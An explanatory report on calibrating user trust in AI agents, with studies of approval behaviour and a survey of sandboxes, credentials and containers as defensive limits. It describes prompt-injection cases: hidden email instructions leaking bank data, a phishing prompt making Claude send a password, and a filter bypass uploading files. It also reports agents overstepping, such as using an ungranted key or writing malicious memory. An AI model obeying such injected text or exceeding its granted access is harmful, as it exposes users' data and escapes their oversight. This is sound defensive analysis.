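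On 22 October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week. The published error rates apply only to Claude Code, so they don't measure how often the reviewer would stop an agent from sending a bank statement to the landlord.

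## How trust can be matched to an agent's reliability

The tenant can check her agent's actions herself, have a reviewing model check them, or let the agent act unchecked. The best choice depends on how often the agent would do something harmful, which she can't observe directly. She has to judge from what it has done so far, and she may trust it too much or too little.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

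Engineers faced this problem with autopilots and factory controls long before language models. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on such systems, describes two kinds of miscalibrated trust. Overtrust exceeds what the automation can do, and distrust falls short of it.

They describe the resulting behaviour with two terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997), misuse and disuse. Misuse is relying on automation where it isn't good enough. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, as some paper mill operators did with automated controllers. The tenant misuses her agent if she lets it reply to her landlord without checking what it wrote, because it has been good at sorting newsletters.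 It is disuse if she searches a hundred messages by hand for her notice period, although the agent has always found such details correctly.

A user's overall level of trust can be accurate without helping her choose between agents. If one agent handles 99% of emails correctly and another 81%, a user who expects 90% from each is right on average but has no reason to prefer the better one. Lee and See call this low resolution, meaning that large differences in capability make little difference to trust.

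They also distinguish two kinds of specificity in trust. With high functional specificity, the tenant trusts the agent to search her lease but not to decide who may see it. With high temporal specificity, her trust changes when the agent changes, for example after an update.

Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who studied trust in organisations, held that people judge each other on ability, benevolence and integrity. An agent shows ability when it finds a tenant's lease and copies the notice period correctly. Benevolence is better judged in the people behind the software, such as whether a skill's author wants to help the tenant or to get her passwords. An agent shows integrity when it keeps to limits, such as showing her each reply before sending it. Most of what she sees in daily use is evidence of ability, from which she can learn little about benevolence or integrity.

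### Counting both kinds of error

Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, describe calibrated trust as a state with neither misuse nor disuse. Researchers can count both, provided they know which of the agent's proposed actions were harmful:

misuse rate = harmful actions approved ÷ harmful actions proposed

disuse rate = harmless actions refused ÷ harmless actions proposed

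Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them harmful. One user reads carefully, approves two of the harmful actions and refuses two of the harmless ones. Another pays no attention and refuses one action in ten at random, so he approves nine of the harmful actions and refuses nine of the harmless ones. Both users approve 90 actions, but the careful user has a misuse rate of 20% and a disuse rate of 2%, while the inattentive user has rates of 90% and 10%. When the two rates add up to 100%, the user is no better than chance at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

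Many studies report only one of the rates. Yan's participants approved 40% of overreach when prompted for every action. This is a misuse rate, and it means little unless we also know how many useful actions they refused. Olieslagers and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of agents by matching each trap with a control in which one detail made acting the right choice. For instance, the user might say yes when asked about sending a draft. OpenClaw passed 401 of 438 controls (92%) and Fo passed 394 of 432 (91%), so Fo's much lower violation rate wasn't the result of refusing to act. An experiment on users could pair approval requests in the same way.

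Both rates describe reliance. To measure trust, researchers have to ask people about it, and they can then sort the answers the same way.

### Trust in OpenClaw, task by task

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) tested whether people trust an agent equally in everything it does. Twenty computer science students each used OpenClaw for five everyday tasks, working with invented documents and a test email account. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5. The table shows the average ratings.

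| Task | Success | Trust | Supervision needed | Wish to approve first | Wish to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.05 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 2.60 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.10 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.15 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
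| Check which file to submit as coursework | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.35 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

Trust was lowest for the email task, at 3.10, and the wish for approval was by far the highest, at 4.65. Both ratings differed significantly between tasks, while those for supervision and checking did not.

All 20 students objected in their written comments that OpenClaw had sent the email without showing it to them first, though many thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret". The user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without permission. One student thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions", even though they had told the agent to send the email once it was written. The reaction was milder in the schedule task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had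 saved a file in their folder without mentioning it.

The researchers conclude that students were reacting more to an action that they couldn't undo and that someone else would see than to high stakes. Checking the coursework had the highest stakes of the five tasks, but students rated it about the same as the low-stakes ones. However, the agent only identified the right file and left the student to submit it, so the student could still catch a mistake. The researchers acknowledge that the two tasks differ in several ways and that their experiment can't separate the effects of those differences.

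The students also rated the email task least successful, so some of the loss of trust may reflect the quality of the email. Quality is a weaker explanation for why they wanted to approve the agent's actions, because the schedule task had the next lowest success rating but one of the lowest ratings for wanting approval. Everyone did the tasks in the same order. The email task came second and was the first in which they saw the agent act on the outside world, so they may have been less startled by the later tasks.

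The study shows that trust was specific to the task, but not that it was calibrated, although the researchers use that word, because they didn't measure how often OpenClaw makes mistakes in each kind of task. The sample was a small group of students from one university who had all used ChatGPT but had never used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. The researchers expect less technical people to be at least as cautious, which is plausible but untested. They also studied only one agent, which sends email without a preview, and another design might not have produced the same regret.

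Afterwards, 18 of the 20 participants rated OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot, and 14 rated it more capable. None ruled out using it, though nine would restrict it to low-risk personal tasks. When asked which safeguards they wanted, 15 chose better previews and 13 chose stronger confirmation prompts. These answers show that people want the final say over an agent's actions, but not whether they would make good decisions with it.

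### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well people judge an agent's plans. In the study, 248 people used an assistant based on GPT-3.5, an early model. For each of six tasks, the assistant wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the plans were flawed. Participants saw each plan and said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome.

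The table covers the 63 participants who could neither edit the plans nor intervene while the agent worked.

| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Outcome was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Change an alarm | Sound | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
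| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

On average, these participants trusted 86% of the flawed plans and 87% of the sound ones. Their rates of misuse (trusting a flawed plan) and disuse (distrusting a sound one) therefore add up to 99%, close to the 100% expected from guessing. He and colleagues found that trust was better calibrated when plans were good, but that is bound to happen when people trust nearly every plan.

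The currency task is the clearest failure. The plan put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one exchange. A tutorial had explained this limit. Even after seeing the outcome, 52% of the participants trusted it. The researchers suggest the plans were convincing because they were clearly structured and covered most of what the task required.

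Some of the other trust was more reasonable than the misuse rate suggests. The credit card repayment plan was flawed, but the agent still got the right result 78% of the time. In the Japan task, the plan was sound, and the agent usually failed by choosing an itinerary that didn't match the request, an error nobody could have foreseen from the plan. Newer models probably write fewer flawed plans, but it is unknown whether people are any better at spotting those that remain.

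### How reliance changes with experience

Experience could help users match their trust to an agent's reliability, because they see more of its successes and mistakes. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

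Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That would be sensible if they interrupted at the right moments. When a model sorted the reasons for interruptions, the most common was to supply technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). The increase in interruptions therefore shows that experienced users still pay attention, but it does not show that they stop more harmful actions.

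The data also have a selection problem. They cover people who joined after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged at least five a day. People who lost confidence in the agent would not have reached 750 sessions. Experienced users may also take on harder work, which needs more correction.

Data from Anthropic's employees provide some evidence that people can come to rely on an agent more as it becomes more reliable. From August to December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they stepped in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, these employees know the product unusually well, and Anthropic had Claude judge which tasks succeeded.

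A study by He and colleagues found that participants with more experience of automatic assistants trusted the agent more but were slightly worse at judging whether its result was correct. The correlation between experience and accurate judgment was weak (−0.20), and the experience was with assistants in general rather than with one agent.

### When checking is worth the time

How much reliability the tenant needs before she stops checking depends on what a check costs and what it prevents. Suppose she takes 20 seconds to check an action and values her time at $30 an hour, so a check costs about $0.17. Suppose also that a harmful action costs her $500, and that checking always catches it. If p is the chance that an action is harmful, checking pays when

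p × $500 > $0.17

or when p is more than 0.00034, about one action in 3,000.

The user doesn't know the chance p that an action will be harmful, but can estimate an upper bound from the agent's record. If p is the same for every action and the actions are independent, the chance of n actions without any harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which n harmless actions in a row would have only a 5% chance of occurring, which is about 3/n when n is large. To bring the bound below one in 3,000, the user needs to see about 9,000 harmless actions in a row.

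At 50 actions a day, the agent would take six months to complete 9,000 actions. Checking them all would take her 50 hours and cost about $1,500, the cost of three harmful actions. The total is three times the cost of one harmful action whatever the prices, because she needs a longer record if checks are cheaper or harm is more expensive.

A shorter record is still informative. After 1,000 harmless actions, the upper bound on the agent's rate of harm is about one in 330, so she can be fairly confident the agent isn't much worse than that. But an agent that does harm once in 1,000 actions, three times the rate at which checking becomes worthwhile, would have a 37% chance of producing the same clean record. The agent's actual rate may also be far below the bound, which is only the highest rate she can't yet rule out.

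The threshold also depends on how much a mistake in the action would cost. If the worst result is a misfiled newsletter that costs her $5 of trouble, checking is worthwhile only when more than about one action in 30 goes wrong. If the agent could lose her $50,000, checking is worthwhile at an error rate of one in 300,000, and no individual user could observe enough actions to show that an agent errs less often than that. The students who wanted to approve an email but not a file search may have thought OpenClaw equally reliable at both, but minded a bad email more.

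Checking doesn't always work, however. Anthropic's paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands. If the tenant does no better and still spends 20 seconds on each action, checking is worthwhile only when more than one action in 400 is harmful. After 50 or more prompts, the testers caught 5%. At that rate, checking is worthwhile only when more than about one action in 150 is harmful.

Suppose her agent does harm once in 1,000 actions. Over 1,000 actions, perfect checking would cost her $170 and save $500 on average. If she caught only the share of harm that the testers caught, she would still pay $170 but save only $68. If she spent two seconds on each prompt and caught that same share, she would pay $17 to save $68, so even a quick look could be worthwhile. But $432 of the expected harm would remain, and she might believe she had dealt with all of it.

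Poor checking also makes the record less informative. If she notices only 13.6% of harmful actions, before or after they happen, she needs about 66,000 apparently harmless actions to show that fewer than one in 3,000 actions is harmful.

### Why a clean record can mislead

The 3/n rule assumes that the next action will be like the earlier ones, which may not hold when an attacker chooses the moment. If the landlord's emails have never contained an instruction to the agent, thousands of correct replies don't show how the agent would respond to one. An attacker may even want the tool to build up a good record first, as with the skills that turned malicious after people had installed them. The tenant can learn more by deliberately attacking the agent in a test than by watching it handle another month of ordinary mail.

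An update can also make the record out of date. A tool that takes 50 actions a day and changes every week performs 350 actions per version. If she counted each version separately, the upper bound would never fall below about one in 120. That is too strict for most updates, which leave much of the program unchanged, but it is right for an update that replaces the model or one in which an attacker has taken over the release. She usually can't tell which kind she has received.

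Users also have reason to be cautious when they give an agent a new task, as Yue found when she moved her agent from a test inbox to her real one. An agent's record also mixes easy actions with difficult ones. If an agent has run nine thousand searches and sent one reply to a landlord, its user has almost no evidence of how reliably it replies, despite the long record of searches.

Users could pool their records of an agent's actions, since 9,000 people could supply 9,000 actions in a minute. This would help with ordinary errors if people reported the harm they noticed and used the same version for similar work. It wouldn't help against an attacker who waits until the tool is popular before attacking.

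### Methods meant to improve calibration

Designers have tried to help users judge automation better by showing them more information or making them think longer. These methods help only if they lower misuse by more than they raise disuse. A method may change how confident users feel without achieving this.

Plan previews have been tested most directly. He and colleagues let some participants edit the agent's plans and some approve or correct each step. Participants in all four groups judged 50% or 51% of plans correctly. Those who could edit the plans were less confident in them, and those who could intervene in the steps were less confident in how the agent carried them out. Neither kind of control made participants' trust better calibrated.

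Letting participants edit plans or approve each step did not significantly improve overall success, and the effects varied by task. When participants could edit plans but not intervene later, the success rate rose from 0% to 10% on the currency task but fell from 95% to 75% on the alarm task, where the original plan was sound. Approving each step was more useful for the Japan trip, where success rose from 6% to 23% because some people noticed the wrong itinerary.

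Previewing a finished email may work better than previewing a plan, because the user can see the recipient and the exact words. Pochampally and colleagues propose such previews, along with separate permissions for each kind of action and a running log of the files an agent accesses. They have not tested this design.

In the older research that He and colleagues review, explanations reduced misuse or disuse in some experiments, but the benefits weren't consistent across settings. Chromik and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people think they understood a system better than they did. Si and colleagues found that when people used a language model to check facts, its convincing explanations led them to rely on it even when it was wrong. An agent's explanation of why it proposes to delete the deposit emails could mislead users in the same way, since a model can write a persuasive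 reason for a bad action as easily as for a good one.

Stated confidence, such as "80% sure", is meant to help users decide when to look more closely. Zhang and colleagues, also cited by He and colleagues, studied people who saw how confident a system was in its predictions, and concluded that calibrating trust was not enough to improve their decisions. To correct a doubtful prediction, a person also needs information the system lacks. A tenant, for example, is more likely to have that information when the doubt is about her own wishes, such as whether she has agreed to a rent increase, than when it is about whether a shell command is safe.

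Deliberate delays can make people think before they accept what a machine proposes. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that designs of this kind reduced reliance on wrong advice, but that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The experiment concerned advice on decisions, not permission prompts. A 20-second delay before every action would also take as much of the tenant's time as a check, so she would do better to keep it for actions she can't undo. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on its models, 0.8% appeared irreversible. Nearly half of the sample was software engineering, so an agent that sends email all day would probably have a higher share of irreversible actions.

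An agent can also direct the user's attention by asking when it is unsure. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, though it may not always ask at the right moment. In the tests by Olieslagers and colleagues, Fo asked the user 0.82 questions per run on the tasks with traps and 0.42 on the controls, where the answer was always yes. It therefore asked about twice as often when a refusal might be needed, but some of its questions were unnecessary. However, the user in these tests was a simulation that always answered according to what it wanted, whereas a tired person might just say yes.

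## Limiting what an agent can do so that less trust is needed

The tenant would need to see about 9,000 harmless actions in a row before she could stop checking an agent that might cost her $500. If the most it could cost her were $5, about 90 would be enough, which would take less than two days at 50 actions a day. She can't do much to make the agent more reliable, but she can limit the damage it can do.

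An enforced limit doesn't depend on the model following instructions. If the mail server rejects every request to delete a message, the emails about the deposit survive even if the agent tries to delete them. Writing "never delete anything" into the agent's instructions doesn't give the same protection, because the model can lose the instruction, as Yue's agent apparently did, or follow a contrary one in the landlord's emails.

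Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal test from February 2026 in which a researcher emailed an employee a ready-made prompt and asked them to run it in Claude Code. The prompt included, among ordinary setup steps, an instruction to send the employee's cloud-computing password to an outside address. Claude sent it in 24 of 25 runs. The model's safeguards look for actions the user didn't ask for, but this instruction came from the user. Limits on which files the agent could read, or where it could send data, would still have stopped the theft. All 25 runs used a prompt that had already worked, so they don't give a general failure rate.

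Models have become much better at resisting instructions hidden in other people's content, but attackers can try repeatedly. If an agent reads a user's email, anyone with the user's address can make 100 attempts. On a benchmark of such attacks, single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time, but attackers who could adapt their attack over 100 attempts succeeded 5% to 6% of the time.

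### How each limit works

An operating-system sandbox restricts which files and network connections a program, and everything that program starts, can use. If the tenant's sandbox allows access only to a folder called "Flat", a command that tries to open her tax returns gets an error, even if she approved the command without reading it.

A container gives a program its own view of the file system, which leaves out any folders the user hasn't shared. The program still uses the computer's kernel, the core of the operating system, and Anthropic warns developers that a flaw in the kernel could in theory let a program escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so it isolates the agent more strongly, but it usually takes more work to set up.

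Running an agent under a separate user account restricts it with the same file permissions that keep members of a household out of one another's documents. A separate computer has none of the user's files on it. Neither protects the online accounts the user logs in to there. An agent with the user's mailbox password can delete the same emails from a spare computer as from the user's laptop.

An online service can enforce limits itself by issuing a restricted credential. Gmail, for instance, has long let apps request read-only access. If an agent has only that credential, the mail server rejects any attempt to send or delete mail, wherever the agent runs and whatever bugs its harness has.

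The tenant can also avoid giving the agent the password. The agent holds a placeholder instead, and a proxy (a program that relays the agent's network traffic) replaces it with the real password as each request leaves. An attacker who takes over the agent can still use the mailbox through it, but can't copy the password and use it elsewhere.

Network limits usually rely on a proxy or firewall that checks each destination against a list of allowed sites. According to Anthropic, they need to be combined with file limits. An agent with an open network connection can send out any file it can read, and an agent that can change any file may be able to alter the system and regain its network access.

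If each add-on had its own permissions, a calendar skill could be given access to only the calendar. Skills don't have such limits, because the list of tools in a skill's header pre-approves those tools but doesn't block others. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts skills with ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI offered until 2024 but few developers or users adopted. A plugin ran on its author's servers and could perform only the operations it had declared. A skill's instructions go into the same text as everything else the model reads, so the harness can't easily tell which actions the skill prompted. A user can put a skill in a sandbox, but Li and colleagues point out that nobody can tell whether the sandbox is strict enough, because the skill never had to state what it needs. An MCP server is easier to confine because it is a separate program that can have its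 own sandbox and credentials.

When a user approves an add-on, the harness can tie the approval to that exact version by storing a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the files. The harness recomputes the hash before each use and stops if it has changed. This would have protected people who installed the copied skills on skills.sh before the attackers added harmful instructions. It doesn't detect changes to an online service that the add-on contacts. If a user approves every new version without reading it, the check only delays an attack, though other people may discover the attack in the meantime. NanoClaw refuses packages published in the last three days for this reason.

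A backup doesn't stop an agent from deleting data, but it lets the user restore that data, provided that the agent can't delete the backup too. If the tenant kept a copy of her mailbox elsewhere, she could restore the emails about the deposit, but she couldn't recall a message that the agent had already sent to her landlord.

### The limits applied to the landlord's emails

Suppose the tenant's agent can read her whole mailbox, reply to her landlord and run commands on her computer. The table shows what each limit would do if she added only that one.

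| Limit | Malicious add-on | Prompt injection | Overreach | Bug in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox, container, or separate account or computer | Narrows: it can't reach her other files | Narrows: the landlord can't get her other files | Narrows: the agent can't damage her other files | Narrows, unless the bug lets an intruder change the boundary |
| Mailbox credential for reading only | Narrows: it can read her mail but not send or delete it | Narrows: the landlord can't have her mail deleted | Closes it for email: no wrong replies or deletions | Narrows: an intruder can only read her mail |
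| Network limited to the mail server and the model's provider | Narrows: it can't contact its author's website, but it can email him | Narrows: hidden instructions can't send data to other sites | Leaves open: a wrong reply goes to an allowed server | Narrows: an intruder has fewer ways to send data out |
| Permissions for each add-on | Narrows: a calendar skill can't open her mail | Leaves open: the agent still reads the landlord's emails | Leaves open | Leaves open |
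| Approval tied to a version | Narrows: it blocks later changes, but not malice in the approved version | Leaves open | Leaves open | Leaves open |
| Backup the agent can't reach | Narrows: she can restore what it deletes, but not undo a theft | Narrows, likewise | Narrows: she can restore deleted emails, but not recall sent ones | Narrows, likewise |

Most of the entries are marked "narrows" because the agent needs the tenant's mail to do its job, and anyone who misdirects the agent can use the same access. The read-only credential is the exception because it removes functions altogether. The tenant would then have to send the replies herself, which is little work if her landlord writes twice a month.

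### How a contained agent can still leak data

Suppose a tenant's agent runs in a container with none of her documents, and a proxy adds her mailbox password to each request. Her landlord sends an email with a hidden instruction to reply with the latest message from her bank, and the model follows it. The container allows the connection to the mail server because the agent couldn't answer any email without it. The proxy adds the password, and the server delivers the reply. The landlord now has her bank balance, even though the container and the proxy both worked as designed.

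Allowing the agent to write only to approved addresses would stop it from emailing a stranger, but the landlord has to be on that list, so the agent could still send the landlord something it shouldn't. NanoClaw's *Security model* states the general problem: "anything the agent can legitimately do, it can do while manipulated." The user would do better to give the agent a mailbox that holds only the landlord's letters, or to read each reply before it goes out.

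The same thing can happen with an approved website. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs code in a virtual machine and lets it contact only listed sites, which must include Anthropic's own service. Outside researchers told Anthropic about a leak in which a file in the user's folder contained instructions for the agent to upload other files to that service using the attacker's account. The filter let the upload through because it checked only the destination. Anthropic changed the filter to accept only requests that carry the session's own credential. It now treats listing a site as permission to use everything the site offers, which often includes file storage.

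### NanoClaw's containers

NanoClaw's developers assume that prompt injection will eventually succeed and try to limit what an attacker can do next. Every active session runs in its own container, which the software removes afterwards. The agent inside can access that session's folder, a workspace shared with related sessions, and some program code it can't change. It can read its own configuration but can't edit it to give itself more access.

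According to NanoClaw's *Hardening*, a user who wants to share another folder with the agent has to add it to a list stored where no container can reach it. Without that list, the agent gets no extra folders. Shared folders are read-only unless the user also allows changes, and NanoClaw always refuses to share certain locations that commonly hold passwords. The agent's keys stay in a separate store outside the container, and a proxy adds them to the agent's requests. If the store is unavailable, the session doesn't start.

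A tenant could use this design to run one agent to deal with her landlord and another for her job. An instruction in the landlord's email couldn't make the first agent open her work files, because they aren't in its container.

The protection has two notable gaps. First, agents have ordinary internet access by default, so one that follows a malicious instruction can send the contents of its workspace anywhere online. NanoClaw has a setting that forces all traffic through the proxy, but it is off by default because it stops some tools from working. Second, the agent's memory outlasts its container. *Don't trust AI agents* (Cohen, 2026) states that nothing an agent does can persist after its container is gone, but NanoClaw's documentation warns that an agent can write malicious instructions into its memory and that these will affect later sessions.

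### What agents restrict by default

The table shows what a user gets without changing any settings. The entry for Codex describes it in June 2026.

| Agent | Boundary | Files | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | None | Whatever the user's account can reach | Open |
| Claude Code | None for shell commands; permission rules or automatic review decide what runs | Whatever the user's account can reach, if the action passes those checks | Open, if the action passes those checks |
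| Codex on the user's computer | Operating-system sandbox | Can change files only in the project folder and temporary folders | Off |
| Claude Cowork | Virtual machine for the code it runs | The folder the user selects | Listed sites only |
| NanoClaw | Container for each session | Its workspace and any folders the user shares | Open |

OpenAI's settings for Codex are stricter than Anthropic's for Claude Code. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says Codex must ask before changing files outside the project or running a command that needs the network. The settings also make the folder holding the project's history read-only, so the agent can't damage the record a user needs to undo its changes. OpenAI requires its own staff to keep Codex in its sandbox and to approve connections to unfamiliar sites.

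Claude Code's sandbox takes one command to switch on, but a user could easily overestimate how much it protects them. According to Anthropic, sandboxed commands can change files only in the project and a few other folders, but by default they can read nearly the whole computer, including files that hold passwords. The sandbox covers only shell commands, so it wouldn't confine a malicious MCP server, which runs outside it with the user's full access. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has changed another setting. When a command fails inside the sandbox, the agent may also propose running the command outside it, and a tired user could approve that like any other prompt.

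Users who want everything behind one boundary can run all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a separate sandbox program. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* tells them to do this whenever they turn off permission prompts. It also warns that no sandbox stops data from reaching the model's provider.

OpenClaw has a fairly strict sandbox. In its usual form, it has no network access, can't change system files, and doesn't let the agent run even a single command outside it, according to OpenClaw's *The trust boundary*. But the sandbox is off unless the user configures it. OpenClaw still calls its defaults conservative, because the program accepts connections only from the same computer and most chat channels don't process messages from unknown senders. Those settings limit who can contact the agent but don't restrict the agent's own access.

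Operating systems provide many of these boundaries, but the agent's developer or user has to apply them. macOS includes the sandbox that Codex and Claude Code use on Macs and the software that runs Cowork's virtual machine. It also requires the user's consent before one program controls another. Microsoft supplies the equivalent virtual machine software for Cowork on Windows. Codex has a sandbox that runs directly on Windows, but Claude Code's does not. When Anthropic's chat app runs code on the company's servers, it uses gVisor, a container sandbox developed by Google. An agent that someone simply starts from a terminal runs in none of these sandboxes.

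Marketplaces do little to limit what skills can do. ClawHub scans skills, but a scan doesn't restrict them after installation. Pandey and colleagues note that users who install a skill are asked to approve only the copying of its folder.

### Measured effects and known flaws

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's sandbox reduced permission prompts by 84%, because commands inside it can run without the user's approval. With that reduction, a user would answer eight prompts in a session instead of 50. This might help her pay attention, but probably not by much, because Anthropic's paid testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session. Most of the added safety therefore has to come from what the sandbox blocks.

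Anthropic gives no comparable figure for how many attacks the sandbox stops. The phishing test suggests the sandbox could greatly reduce theft of stored passwords, but the company didn't report repeating the test with the sandbox on. It would also have had to change the settings, since sandboxed commands can read password files by default.

The effect on users' work is also unmeasured, though Anthropic's manual lists many things that fail in Claude Code's sandbox. Docker, a common program for running containers, doesn't work in it, nor do most database connections, and copying text to the clipboard can fail. The usual remedy is to let the affected program run outside the sandbox, where it has the user's full access. Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so if the machine failed to start, the user couldn't use Cowork at all. Anthropic moved the agent's main loop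 out of the virtual machine but still used the machine to run code for the agent.

Researchers have also found flaws in these boundaries. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of Claude Code processing material from a project folder before asking whether the user trusted the folder. A user who opened a stranger's project only to look at it could have run the stranger's code. Anthropic fixed this by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before processing the material.

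Anthropic found that established components, such as gVisor and the software that runs virtual machines, held up well, while the network filter it had written for Cowork failed. This matters to people who generate their own agents. The tenant could reasonably have a model write her email script, but she should run it in an existing container rather than have the model also write the software that confines it.

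Isolation can also hide an agent from the people responsible for it. Companies that considered using Cowork found that their security software couldn't monitor activity inside its virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators export logs afterwards, but it admits that this is not the same as live monitoring.

### Whether limits defeat the purpose of an agent

An agent is useful because of what it can access. Zavodchik and Ganor (2026), in *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw*, set out the pessimistic view that unrestricted access is OpenClaw's main attraction and is incompatible with security, so any effective limit defeats the purpose. Steinberger's experience supports this view, since his agent could answer his voice message only because it found a key that nobody had given it for transcription. In a strict sandbox, it would have reported that it couldn't play the file.

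Zavodchik and Ganor, of the security company Akamai, reply that not every task needs unrestricted access, and recommend giving agents their own accounts with narrow, temporary permissions. To answer the landlord, the agent needs one email thread, the lease, and permission to send one message. It could get that access when the tenant makes the request and lose it once the reply is sent. If she later asks it to compare energy suppliers, it would get access to her bills and a web browser, but not her mail. The agent then could not steal her mail even if a supplier's website contained hidden instructions to do so.

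Some agents already work partly like this. When OpenClaw hands a coding session to a rented machine, it issues credentials that expire after ten minutes. When a sandboxed command in Claude Code's automatic mode needs a new website, the agent names the site, a second model reviews the request, and the permission ends when the command finishes.

Granting access for each task requires someone to decide what the task needs. If the user decides, she faces the repeated prompts that people stop reading. If a model decides, it will sometimes be wrong, though a mistake would expose only that task's data rather than everything on the computer. The approach suits requests whose needs are clear in advance, such as a reply to a landlord, much better than open-ended ones such as "sort out my move", where the agent may not know what it needs until it is halfway through. Open-ended requests therefore require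 the user to accept either more interruptions or more risk.

### Whether people use limits, and what they do behind them

Cohen, who created a competing agent, wrote in February 2026 that most OpenClaw users never turn on its sandbox. He gave no data, but the claim is plausible because people often keep default settings. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off, but this doesn't show how many of those sessions were sandboxed. Some may have run in containers, as the company recommends, and others with no protection at all.

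People seem to relax when they think an agent is contained. Most of the developers surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they were more likely to grant access in an isolated environment. That is often sensible, and Anthropic publishes a ready-made container so that Claude Code can run there without approvals. But it is a mistake for users to also stop checking actions that the boundary doesn't cover. Respondents reported only what they would allow, so the survey can't show how often users make this mistake.

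A user who stops reading prompts because she has a sandbox may end up more or less safe, depending on how well she was checking before. Suppose an agent attempts 10 harmful actions and the sandbox blocks five. A careful user who would have caught eight by reading every prompt is worse off if she stops, since five get through instead of two. A user who catches only 17%, as Anthropic's paid testers did early in a session, would have let about eight through, so the sandbox helps her even if she never reads another prompt. Both users would do better to keep checking the actions that the sandbox can't block, such as the tenant's replies to her landlord.
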